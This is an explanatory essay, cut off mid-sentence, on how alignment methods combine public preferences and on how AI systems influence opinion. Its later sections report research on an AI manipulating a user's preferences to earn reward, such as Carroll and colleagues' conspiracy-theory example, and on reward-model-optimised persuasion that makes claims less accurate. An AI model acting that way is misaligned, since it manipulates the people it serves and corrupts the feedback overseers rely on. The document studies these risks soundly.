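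1. Take any answer *y*. Its Borda score is the rate at which it actually wins comparisons. The fitted scores also predict a winning rate for it.
2. If the software raises *r*(*y*) slightly, the total penalty changes in proportion to the predicted winning rate minus the actual one. At the lowest total, no small change can help, so the two rates must be equal:

 Borda(*y*) = average over all answers *z* of 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))))

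3. The right-hand side increases with *r*(*y*) and depends on *y* in no other way. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

Suppose the 100 voters from the earlier example compare three possible answers, A, B and C. At first 51 rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A, and then two voters switch from the first ranking to the second. Only the gaps between scores matter, so A's score can be fixed at zero. The best-fitting scores are then 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C before the switch, and 0.80 for B and −0.71 for C after it. The training favours B both times. No single set of scores can reproduce this group's preferences, so the scores before the switch imply that 67 per cent of people preferred B to A, when 49 per cent did.

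Some developers ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this, and the result is a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Before the two voters change their preferences, A beats both rivals, B beats only C, and C beats neither. Afterwards, B beats both rivals, C beats A by 51 to 49, and A beats neither. A therefore falls from first place to last under this rule, although the same change left the first system's target unchanged.

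Both systems reflect the voters' preferences. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and critics object that it favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. Majority labels preserve A's narrow majority but treat a 51 per cent majority the same as a 99 per cent one. Someone who saw only the trained models could conclude that opinion had stayed the same or that it had reversed, depending on a choice the developer made while cleaning the data.

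Real reward models don't meet the ideal conditions because they score all answers with one shared set of parameters, so raising the score of one answer also changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that reward models that add up fixed features of an answer can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. Such unanimous disagreement is probably rare, but the theorem shows that a reward model can fail to match the Borda count in practice.

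### How training magnifies small gaps

The third step can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(*β* × *r*(*y*))

The number *β* is large when the penalty for changing the model is weak. A gap of 0.1 between two scores multiplies the relative odds of the two answers by exp(*β* × 0.1), which is about 1.1 when *β* is 1 and 7.4 when *β* is 20.

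Suppose a company trains a model on residents' choices between an answer that recommends keeping the road charge and one that recommends abolishing it, and that the model was equally likely to give either answer before training. The reward gap is log(0.54 / 0.46), or 0.16, when 54 per cent support the charge, and −0.12 when 47 per cent do. The table shows how often the trained model would recommend keeping the charge:

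| *β* | With 54 per cent support | With 47 per cent support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 5 | 69 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 20 | 96 per cent | 8 per cent |

With *β* at 1, the model's answers would match the division of opinion in the city, but with *β* at 20, a seven-point drop in the poll would nearly reverse its advice. If the drop were a phantom swing, training would magnify it just as much. Someone who inferred public opinion from these answers would also wrongly think that the city had been almost unanimous in both weeks.

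### When the same answer appears twice

The Borda score of an answer depends on which other answers are in the data. Language models tend to produce many slightly different wordings of the same answer, and each one counts as a separate alternative.

The three areas of the city disagree about how to spend the income from the charge. Residents prefer buses to cycle lanes, cycle lanes to road repairs, and road repairs to buses, each by two to one. With one answer for each option, all three have a Borda score of 0.5. If the data also include a second answer that recommends cycle lanes in slightly different words, buses beat both versions, so their score rises to 0.56, while cycle lanes stay at 0.5 and road repairs fall to 0.44. If the next batch of data instead contains two versions of the road repairs answer, cycle lanes come first. An AI trained on each batch in turn would change its recommendation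 from buses to cycle lanes because of a paraphrase, even though residents' preferences had not changed.

Removing exact copies is easy, but deciding when two different texts give the same answer is harder. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that gives an answer less weight the more closely other answers resemble it. In the example, each version of the cycle lanes answer would count for half, which would restore the tie. Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a near-duplicate then has little effect on the scores. The developer still has to choose how to measure resemblance, and a poor measure might treat two opposing answers as copies because they share most of their words.

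### What comparisons cannot show

Even perfect data on which option each person prefers do not show how strongly they prefer it. Suppose each resident has a utility between 0 and 1 for each option and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that her choice is almost random when she barely cares. Suppose also that *η*, which measures how reliably choices follow utilities, is 5. A resident whose utilities for two options differ by 0.1 then picks the better one 62 per cent of the time, and a resident whose utilities differ by 1 picks it 99 per cent of the time.

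In one city, every resident prefers to keep the charge by 0.03 points of utility. In another, nine residents in ten prefer to keep it by 0.08 points, and the tenth, who drives to work every day, prefers to abolish it by 1 point. People in both cities choose to keep the charge in about 54 per cent of comparisons, so no method can tell the cities apart with only one comparison per person. But keeping the charge raises average utility by 0.03 points in the first city and lowers it by about 0.03 points in the second.

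Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this ignorance can cost. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility anyone could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the utility they might have had. Gölz and colleagues proved that, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

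(*η* / 2) × (1 + exp(−*η*)) / (1 − exp(−*η*))

The limit is about 1.08 when *η* is 1 and 2.5 when *η* is 5. It grows as choices become more reliable, because a person who always picks her favourite reveals nothing about how strongly she prefers it.

RLHF does worse than this limit. When nothing ties the trained model to its earlier behaviour, its worst-case distortion is at least about *η* for large *η*, roughly twice the limit. When the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, as it does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with *η* or even be unbounded, depending on how the developer picks the pairs of answers. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. These theorems cover only worst cases, so they do not show how much utility the users of any existing model lose.

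Asking each person more than one question could help. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the distribution of preferences if those preferences have a simple enough structure. But a developer would have to keep each person's answers together, whereas RLHF usually pools them. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

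### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues developed, performs as well as is possible under the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved. It treats training as a game between two language models instead of using a single set of scores. Each model is trained to give answers that people prefer to the other's. The developer looks for a mix of answers that no rival mix can beat more than half the time.

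If one answer beats every other by a majority, Nash learning always gives that answer. If the majorities form a cycle, it mixes the answers. Asked how to spend the income from the road charge, it would recommend buses, cycle lanes and road repairs a third of the time each, which reflects the disagreement better than picking one. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning's distortion stays within the limit however the developer chooses the pairs and however close the model must stay to its earlier behaviour.

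However, this guarantee about average utility does not make the method stable. In the example with 100 voters, it gives answer A every time before the two voters move and answer B every time afterwards. RLHF has a worse guarantee, but it favours B both before and after the move.

The guarantee also covers only the average, so a minority can still do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to groups that the developer names in advance, such as users of different ages or professions. Their method lets the model answer people differently depending on their groups, which may overlap. They prove that, with enough data, the method meets the same limit within every group at once. The data required rises slowly with the number of groups but steeply when one of them is very small.

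They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. They also used ratings, generated by a language model, of six answers to one question. Both are small tests of the mathematics. The method is also of little use for a decision like the road charge, which has to be the same for everyone.

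### Answers in proportion to opinion

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to the sudden flips that both RLHF and Nash learning can produce. When two groups are almost equal in size, either method can make the model always give the answer the slightly larger group prefers, so a tiny change in the data can reverse the result. They propose that the model should give each answer in rough proportion to the number of people who like it best.

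Pairwise comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people like an answer best, but they do set an upper limit. If 49 per cent of people prefer B to A, then B can be the favourite of at most 49 per cent. For each answer *i*, Kim and colleagues take *uᵢ*, the lowest share of people who prefer it to any one rival, and set

probability of answer *i* = *uᵢ* / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₘ*)

where *m* is the number of answers. In the example with 100 voters, the limits are 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0 for C, since everyone prefers B to C. These add up to 1, so the limits are also the probabilities. The same two voters then have very different effects under the four methods:

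| Method | Before two voters move | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | B | B |
| RLHF with majority labels | A | B |
| Nash learning | A | B |
| Proportional method | A 51 per cent, B 49 per cent | A 49 per cent, B 51 per cent |

The first two rows show the answer with the highest reward, which training would favour heavily when *β* is large. Only the proportional method's output changes by about as much as opinion did. However, it often gives answers that most people like less. Kim and colleagues proved that no method can both guarantee every group a share of the answers and always choose an answer that beats all others by a majority. With rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the fully proportional method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 60 per cent of comparisons, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF.

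Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one test, it named a favourite colour on behalf of 1,000 simulated people. For each colour, they divided its share of the model's answers by the share of people who liked it best, and took the lowest ratio as the score. A perfectly proportional model would score 1. Their method scored 0.09, and direct preference optimisation scored 0.00. In a second test, on writing style, with preferences supplied by GPT-4.1, the scores were 0.50 and 0.38. The method can therefore be used on a language model and makes its answers more proportional, but they remain far from fully proportional, and the respondents were simulated.

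A chatbot that talks to thousands of people can give a mixture of answers, but a city has to make a single decision about whether to charge drivers. For that decision, the proportional method would amount to a lottery with a 54 per cent chance of choosing the charge.

### People who answer strategically

The A supporters in the example can manipulate a reward model in the same way as the Borda count. If 48 of the original 51 falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda score drops from 0.745 to 0.505, just below A's 0.51, and training favours A. The developer would see only an apparent drop in B's popularity.

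The trick backfires against the proportional method. The false claims raise C's limit from 0 to 0.48, so the three limits add up to 1.48, and A's probability falls from 51 to 34 per cent. Kim and colleagues proved that a group making up a share *w* of the population cannot push its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*) / 2 by misreporting. This guarantee is weak, since the limit for a group of 10 per cent is 55 per cent. In the film test, however, manipulation raised a group's favourite by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a nearly proportional version of their method.

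Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for ways to combine preferences in which nobody can gain by misreporting their own. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, such as a patient's age and time on a waiting list. One method that works under this assumption is to hold a separate vote on each decision the AI will face, counting only which option each person prefers, so that nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they prefer it. Another is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences.

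Both results are theorems, and the researchers used real preferences about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and answers from language models to illustrate how such methods would affect people's welfare. They assumed that the developer already knew each person's reported preferences, and left aside the difficulty of learning them from a few noisy choices. They describe separate work on that difficulty by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who propose the median of individual estimates as a nearly manipulation-proof alternative to pooling. An extreme report has little effect on this median, as with the median of residents' favourite charges.

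However, when only the direction of each preference counts, the daily driver who would lose a full point has the same influence as a neighbour who barely cares. The vote may therefore favour an option that makes residents worse off on average.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies usually hire a small group of people to compare an AI's answers. Some developers have also asked members of the public directly what rules an AI should follow.

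*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans in 2023 to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles to guide its training. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They began with 21 statements of their own on Polis, the deliberation platform, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants voted on these and on statements that other participants added, casting 38,252 votes in total. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not satisfy, which left 275 of the more than 1,100 statements.

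To combine the votes, they first used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The score of each statement was then

P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

A statement with 90 per cent agreement in both groups scores 0.81. A statement with 99 per cent agreement in a large group and 40 per cent in a small one scores 0.40, so a majority cannot simply outvote a minority. The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

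This rule is good at finding common ground but cannot settle a question that divides people. If 90 per cent of one group of residents and 15 per cent of the other support the road charge, keeping the charge scores 0.14, and abolishing it would score no higher. Whether a statement passes the cut-off also depends on how the software groups people. A statement with 86 per cent agreement in every group scores 0.74 with two groups and passes. If the software sorted the same people into three groups after a later survey, and nobody had changed their vote, the statement would score 0.64 and fail.

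Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively, whereas the other model might refuse to answer. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with the company's constitution in some areas and differed in others. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. They also held only one round of voting, so their results describe opinion in 2023 but not how it changed.

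### OpenAI's survey and the assemblies

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained each ranking.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, by having its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

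An AI model or a researcher looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt without using a voting rule. They accepted some, postponed some, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. The immediate result was a set of planned changes to the document, not a newly trained model. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes captured what they meant, and it acknowledges that such a heavily automated process may not have enough legitimacy.

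OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in more public feedback of this kind. But the published account of the 2025 survey gives no earlier figure to compare with the 80 per cent. A later figure would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that the rankings depend on which model interprets the Spec, so agreement could change with the model even if the public's views stayed the same.

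The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists four other exercises from 2023, each with its own question and participants. Policymakers at a summit on democracy discussed the effects of generative AI. Members of the American public ranked the risks of AI by voting on statements. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says this exercise would inform how developers test and release models. Taiwan's digital ministry consulted people on subjects including copyright and discrimination. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, asked how it should respond to the use of openly licensed work in AI training. The exercises were meant to influence policies and tests, and none was used to train a model.

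The exercises used different questions, participants and rules, so together they cannot show how opinion has changed. To detect a shift, a developer would have to put the same statements to a new sample recruited in the same way, and combine both sets of answers by the same rule. Even then, many people in the second sample would have talked to chatbots the developer had trained since the first sample was taken, which could have influenced their answers.

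## When an AI influences the opinion it follows

An AI that follows public opinion can also change it, through its decisions or through what it tells people. A higher road charge, for example, may anger drivers or win them over by clearing the streets. If the AI then treats the next poll as independent evidence, it may mistake its own influence for confirmation that it was right.

Suppose the city's AI also runs an information service that answers residents' questions about the charge. One week, a phantom swing lowers measured support from 54 to 47 per cent. The AI concludes that residents have turned against the charge, and the service begins to put complaints first in its answers. Each month 30 per cent of residents consult the service, and the new answers turn a fifth of the supporters among them into opponents. Real support falls to about 51 per cent after one month and just under 48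 after two. By then the polls are accurate again, but they show almost the same fall as the misleading poll. More careful polling would not reveal the mistake, because residents now really hold these views.

### Whose judgement should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when developers train an AI to satisfy preferences that the AI can change. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the AI observes the state of the world and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. Carroll and colleagues let the person who judges the actions change as well. Their version has five parts:

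- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *Θ*, the person's possible "cognitive states", which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- *A*, the actions the AI can take
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* changes the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from *θ* to *θ′*
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the reward that a person in cognitive state *θ* would give to that step

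In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he gives the first exposure a reward of −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further one +100, so the total is positive by the third. If the AI's training rewards it for Bob's reactions at each moment, and it plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him the theories and the converted Bob would want it always to show them, so no strategy is best by both standards.

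Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores any objections she had before the AI changed her |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
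| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how she changes | Often leaves the AI with little or nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person at the present step only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
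| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the developer considers correct | Requires the developer to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person she could become | Often permits only inaction |

These objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

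An AI can also influence a person by following their initial preferences, though this seems safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Planning only a short way ahead removes some incentives to influence people, but not all. Suppose the city scores its AI by weekly approval, and a publicity campaign would lower approval by 10 points in its first week and leave it 2 points higher than otherwise in every later week. An AI that planned four weeks ahead would not run the campaign, but one that planned a year ahead would, for a total gain of 92 points. But clickbait raises engagement immediately and damages trust later, so even a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

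ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if the AI had done nothing:

expected reward with the AI, judged by *θ* ≥ expected reward without it, judged by *θ*, for every *θ*

The AI must choose a strategy that passes this test, and it may not choose one if another passing strategy would be better for some version of the person and worse for none. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Only inaction would also pass for an information service that could turn a city from supporting the charge to opposing it, since the present majority would reject the change. Carroll and colleagues think their model could extend to a group's combined preferences, but they do not develop that version.

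We cannot tell from the mathematics whether an influence is legitimate. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with language lessons that Bob finds tedious until he can speak the language, the numbers would be the same, but he might later be glad of the lessons.

*Constructive Alignment* replies that an AI cannot avoid influencing preferences, because people form them partly through the tools they use and the questions they answer. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the figures are equivalent. Developers should therefore govern how preferences change, ensuring that the changes rest on accurate information, do not result from manipulation, and are ones people would endorse on reflection.

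This is a reasonable objection to treating inaction as neutral, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it is hard to say what inaction means in practice. But someone has to judge whether a change meets these standards. If the city left that to its AI, the AI would be judging its own influence on opinions about its own decisions.

### The DeepMind model

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, move from one person to a population. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, in a society whose conditions keep changing. Three quantities describe each pair:

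- *V*, the values the person holds
- *M*, the assistant's model of those values
- *E*, the environment, meaning the values that would suit present conditions best

Each is a list of 60 numbers, 40 for values that concern the whole society and 20 for values that concern a local group. At each step the assistant updates its model:

*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *λ*) × *M*(*t*) + *λ* × *V*(*t*)

This is the same moving average that an analyst can use to smooth polls. The learning rate *λ* determines how quickly the assistant notices that its user has changed. The person's values then change as follows:

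*V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + *α* × (*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)) + *w* × (*E*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)) + social influence + random exploration

The influence strength *α*, which Tomašev and colleagues call "alignment strength", determines how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards its model of her. The learning weight *w* determines how quickly the user adapts to the environment through her own experience. Social influence pulls her towards the average of her neighbours.

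Because *M* is an average of her past values, the assistant always pulls her back towards them. A simple case shows how much this matters. It has one person, no social influence or exploration, and an environment that moves steadily by 0.002 a step, with *α* and *λ* at 0.1 and *w* at 0.05. These are the default settings of the simulations, except that the simulated environment drifts in random directions.

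1. In the long run, *V* and *M* both move as fast as the environment, 0.002 a step.
2. The assistant's model moves by *λ* times its distance from the person's values. That distance must therefore be 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02.
3. The assistant pulls the person back by *α* times that distance, or 0.002 a step.
4. To keep moving forward by 0.002 against this pull, she must learn 0.004 a step from the environment. She learns 0.05 times her distance from it, so that distance is 0.08.

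The general formula is

lag = drift × (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*)

Without AI influence, *α* is zero and the lag is 0.04. The assistant's influence therefore doubles the lag, from 20 steps of change to 40. A faster learning rate of 0.5 would reduce the lag to 0.048.

People in the model have little reason to notice the problem. They are more likely to use the assistant the more closely it matches their present values, and under the default settings they would use it more than 99 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", because an assistant can agree with its user while both fall behind events.

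They also simulated sudden shocks, in which the environment jumps and people's values no longer suit it. They counted how many steps the population needed to regain 90 per cent of its earlier average utility. After a jump of 0.8, recovery took longer when the assistants had more influence. After an extreme jump of 1.5, a population with *α* at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with *α* at 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants. When they varied both *α* and *λ*, recovery slowed sharply where *α* was above 0.25 and *λ* was below 0.1, which meant the assistants had strong influence and an out-of-date model of the user.

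One extension of the model is especially relevant to an AI that follows public opinion. It lets institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate *κ*:

speed of change = outside speed / (1 + (*κ* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*))

If *κ* is 0.05 and the other settings stay the same, AI influence reduces the speed of social change from a half to a third of what outside conditions alone would produce. The assistants slow the change in people, which in turn slows the institutions that follow them.

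### What the model leaves out

These numbers all come from simulations, not from observations of real people. Nobody has measured *α* for an actual assistant, and a step does not correspond to a day or a month. The simulations also give everyone an assistant and the same settings. Their assistants serve individuals, whereas the city's AI speaks to everyone at once.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that in a steadily drifting environment, more influence from the assistant always makes the long-run error larger. The proof depends on the assumption that the assistant can only pull people towards their past values, which suit the changing environment less well than their present ones. An assistant that told its user about new conditions might help her adapt faster, but the basic model doesn't include this effect.

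Every shock in the simulations is also a real change in the environment, and the assistant observes its user's values without error, so faster updating brings mostly benefits. The model includes no phantom swings and therefore does not measure the harm of following one. Its results do not show that the city should respond quickly to a noisy poll. The researchers also warn that rapid adjustment could make a system oscillate.

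Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing *α* and raising *λ* whenever people fall behind the environment. In simulations, this released people from outdated values. But the method requires the AI to know where the environment is, and they concede that a real system would need an indirect measure. They also acknowledge that not all change is good. If a society began to abandon human rights protections, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them.

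*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a population becoming confident in false beliefs because of a feedback loop. Its formal model attributes this to the loop and to people trusting AI too much. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the study found that the concepts people discussed became less diverse when new model versions were released. The paper treats this as partial support for its hypothesis, but a new version might also have attracted different users or new kinds of task, so the timing alone does not establish that the models narrowed anyone's thinking.

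### How far a conversation moves people

Experiments provide much stronger evidence that a chatbot can change political opinions, at least for a time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assigned 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted agreement by almost 12 points out of 100 compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

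Instructing a model to give facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than only telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the individual user added less than half a point on average. Another method used a reward model, trained to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's belief, to choose the AI's reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. RLHF also uses reward models, so a developer needs little new technology to make an AI influence people on purpose. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

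*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in three experiments on British policy issues. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
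|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

Among people who at first opposed the assigned position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When restricted to a human's typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

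These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the newer experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and the participants had had only a few conversations. It is still unknown whether regular use would sustain the effect.

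In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI persuasion had sizeable effects on political behaviour such as signing petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, that study also showed that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. An AI could therefore get many people to sign a petition against the road charge without changing the polls much, or change the polls without adding many signatures.

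These results put a rough limit on how far the city's information service could move opinion in a week. If one persuasive conversation moves a resident by 13 points, more than half of all residents would need to have such a conversation to move average opinion by seven points. This is only a guide, because points on an agreement scale are not the same as percentage points of support. A sudden seven-point fall is therefore unlikely to come from conversations alone, but a service that residents use throughout the year could cause a slow drift of that size.

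The experimenters also told the AI to argue for a position, which a city would presumably not do. But an AI can influence people without being told to argue. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people's views on a policy issue shifted after they wrote about it with help from an opinionated language model.

Telling people that an AI is influencing them reduces its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by at least 2 points on each of the 60 issues. The estimated effect of a label was small. Such a warning works only if the operator knows that its system is persuading people and admits it.

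### Separating the AI's influence from other causes

Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how people's preferences develop with the AI and how they would have developed without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but a city can estimate the difference by withholding the AI from some people at random.

Suppose the city randomly chooses half of its residents to receive the AI's conversational answers about the charge and gives the rest a fixed page of basic facts. Support starts at 54 per cent in both groups. Three months later it is 48 per cent in the first group and 52 per cent in the second. Since the groups differ only by chance and in what the service told them, the best estimate is that the AI's conversations account for four of the six points lost in the first group, and other causes for the remaining two.

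The city would need a large survey to be confident. With 1,000 respondents in each group, the standard error of the four-point difference is about 2.2 points, so the difference could still be due to chance. With 5,000 in each group, the standard error falls to 1 point. The analyst should also compare everyone in the two groups, including residents who never consulted the service, because people who choose to ask about the charge may already be angrier about it than those who don't.

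What the comparison group receives affects what the experiment measures. Hackenburg and colleagues used a conversation about a neutral topic, while *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an unrelated video or a blank page. A page of facts about the charge can itself persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was only 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. The city's experiment would therefore measure the influence that conversation adds to the page, but not the page's own influence.

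Residents also talk to one another. If a woman repeats the AI's complaints to a neighbour in the comparison group and his opinion changes too, the difference between the groups understates the AI's influence. The city can reduce this problem by withholding the service from whole districts, but it then has far fewer units to compare.

A staggered roll-out lets the city compare districts without permanently denying any of them the service. The city could introduce it in one of six districts each month, in random order. If support falls in each district soon after the service arrives there, the AI is a likely cause. If support falls everywhere in the same month, the city should look for another cause, such as the news that the bus lanes will not open. Six districts can start in 720 different orders, so unrelated local changes would be unlikely to match the schedule by chance. The analyst should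 compare each new district with those still waiting, rather than with those that began months earlier, because the AI's effect there may already be fading.

This works for the information service but less well for the charge itself, which applies to everyone who drives into the centre. For small changes to the charge, the city could randomise the timing, as King, Schneer and White did with news articles, by setting two possible dates and choosing between them by lot. It would need many such changes before the average effect became clear, and the charge might change only once a year.

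Whichever design the city uses, another body should measure opinion. If the same AI advises residents, writes the poll questions and interprets the answers, it can change the result at every stage, even unintentionally. An independent statistical office could choose the sample and wording and keep the list of respondents secret so the AI could not treat them differently. The city should also avoid training the AI on the office's results as a measure of success, because that would recreate the incentive in Carroll and colleagues' real-time objective.

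Even an unbiased, independent poll would measure opinions that the AI had influenced. It would still find the 48 per cent in the group that used the service, so the office also needs the comparison group. That group becomes less informative over time, as its members live with the AI's decisions, hear its arguments from others and perhaps use other chatbots. After several years, their views will no longer show what the city would have thought without AI.

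The city also cannot add the four points back to measured support, because the residents who changed their minds now oppose the charge. Some may have changed their minds because the service correctly told them that the bus lanes had never opened.

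## How much evidence is enough to act

The AI has several possible explanations for the fall from 54 to 47 per cent, and it can rarely prove any of them. It can still estimate how likely each one is, and weigh the harm of wrongly cutting the charge against the harm of wrongly leaving it unchanged. The probabilities and estimates of harm below are invented. A real city would need its own, and small differences in these numbers can change the right decision.

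### How likely a real shift is

Say that in any given week there is a 2 per cent chance of a real shift and a 5 per cent chance of a phantom swing. The city would then have about one real shift a year and two or three phantom swings. If both predict the seven-point drop equally well, and chance almost never produces one, then after the drop

P(real shift) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 2/7 ≈ 0.29

Ruling out chance has therefore not made a real shift likely. Weighting can also make the standard error 30 per cent larger. Chance then accounts for a small share of the total probability, and the probability of a real shift falls to about 26 per cent.

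The AI can improve on this by consulting a panel whose members gave their views before the drop. Assume that the panel shows the drop 90 per cent of the time after a real shift and 9 per cent of the time otherwise. The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds after the panel = odds before × (0.90 / 0.09) = 2/5 × 10 = 4

Odds of four to one are a probability of 80 per cent. If the panel shows no drop, the probability of a real shift falls to about 4 per cent.

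The factor of ten is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. A repeat of the ordinary poll a week later has a much lower ratio, because a phantom swing can easily last a week. If a second low result would follow 90 per cent of real shifts and 80 per cent of phantom swings, it would raise the probability of a real shift only from 29 to 31 per cent.

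### The threshold for acting

Let *B* be the gain from cutting the charge when support has really fallen, and *C* the loss from cutting it when support has not fallen, both compared with leaving the charge alone. If *p* is the probability of a real shift, a cut is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

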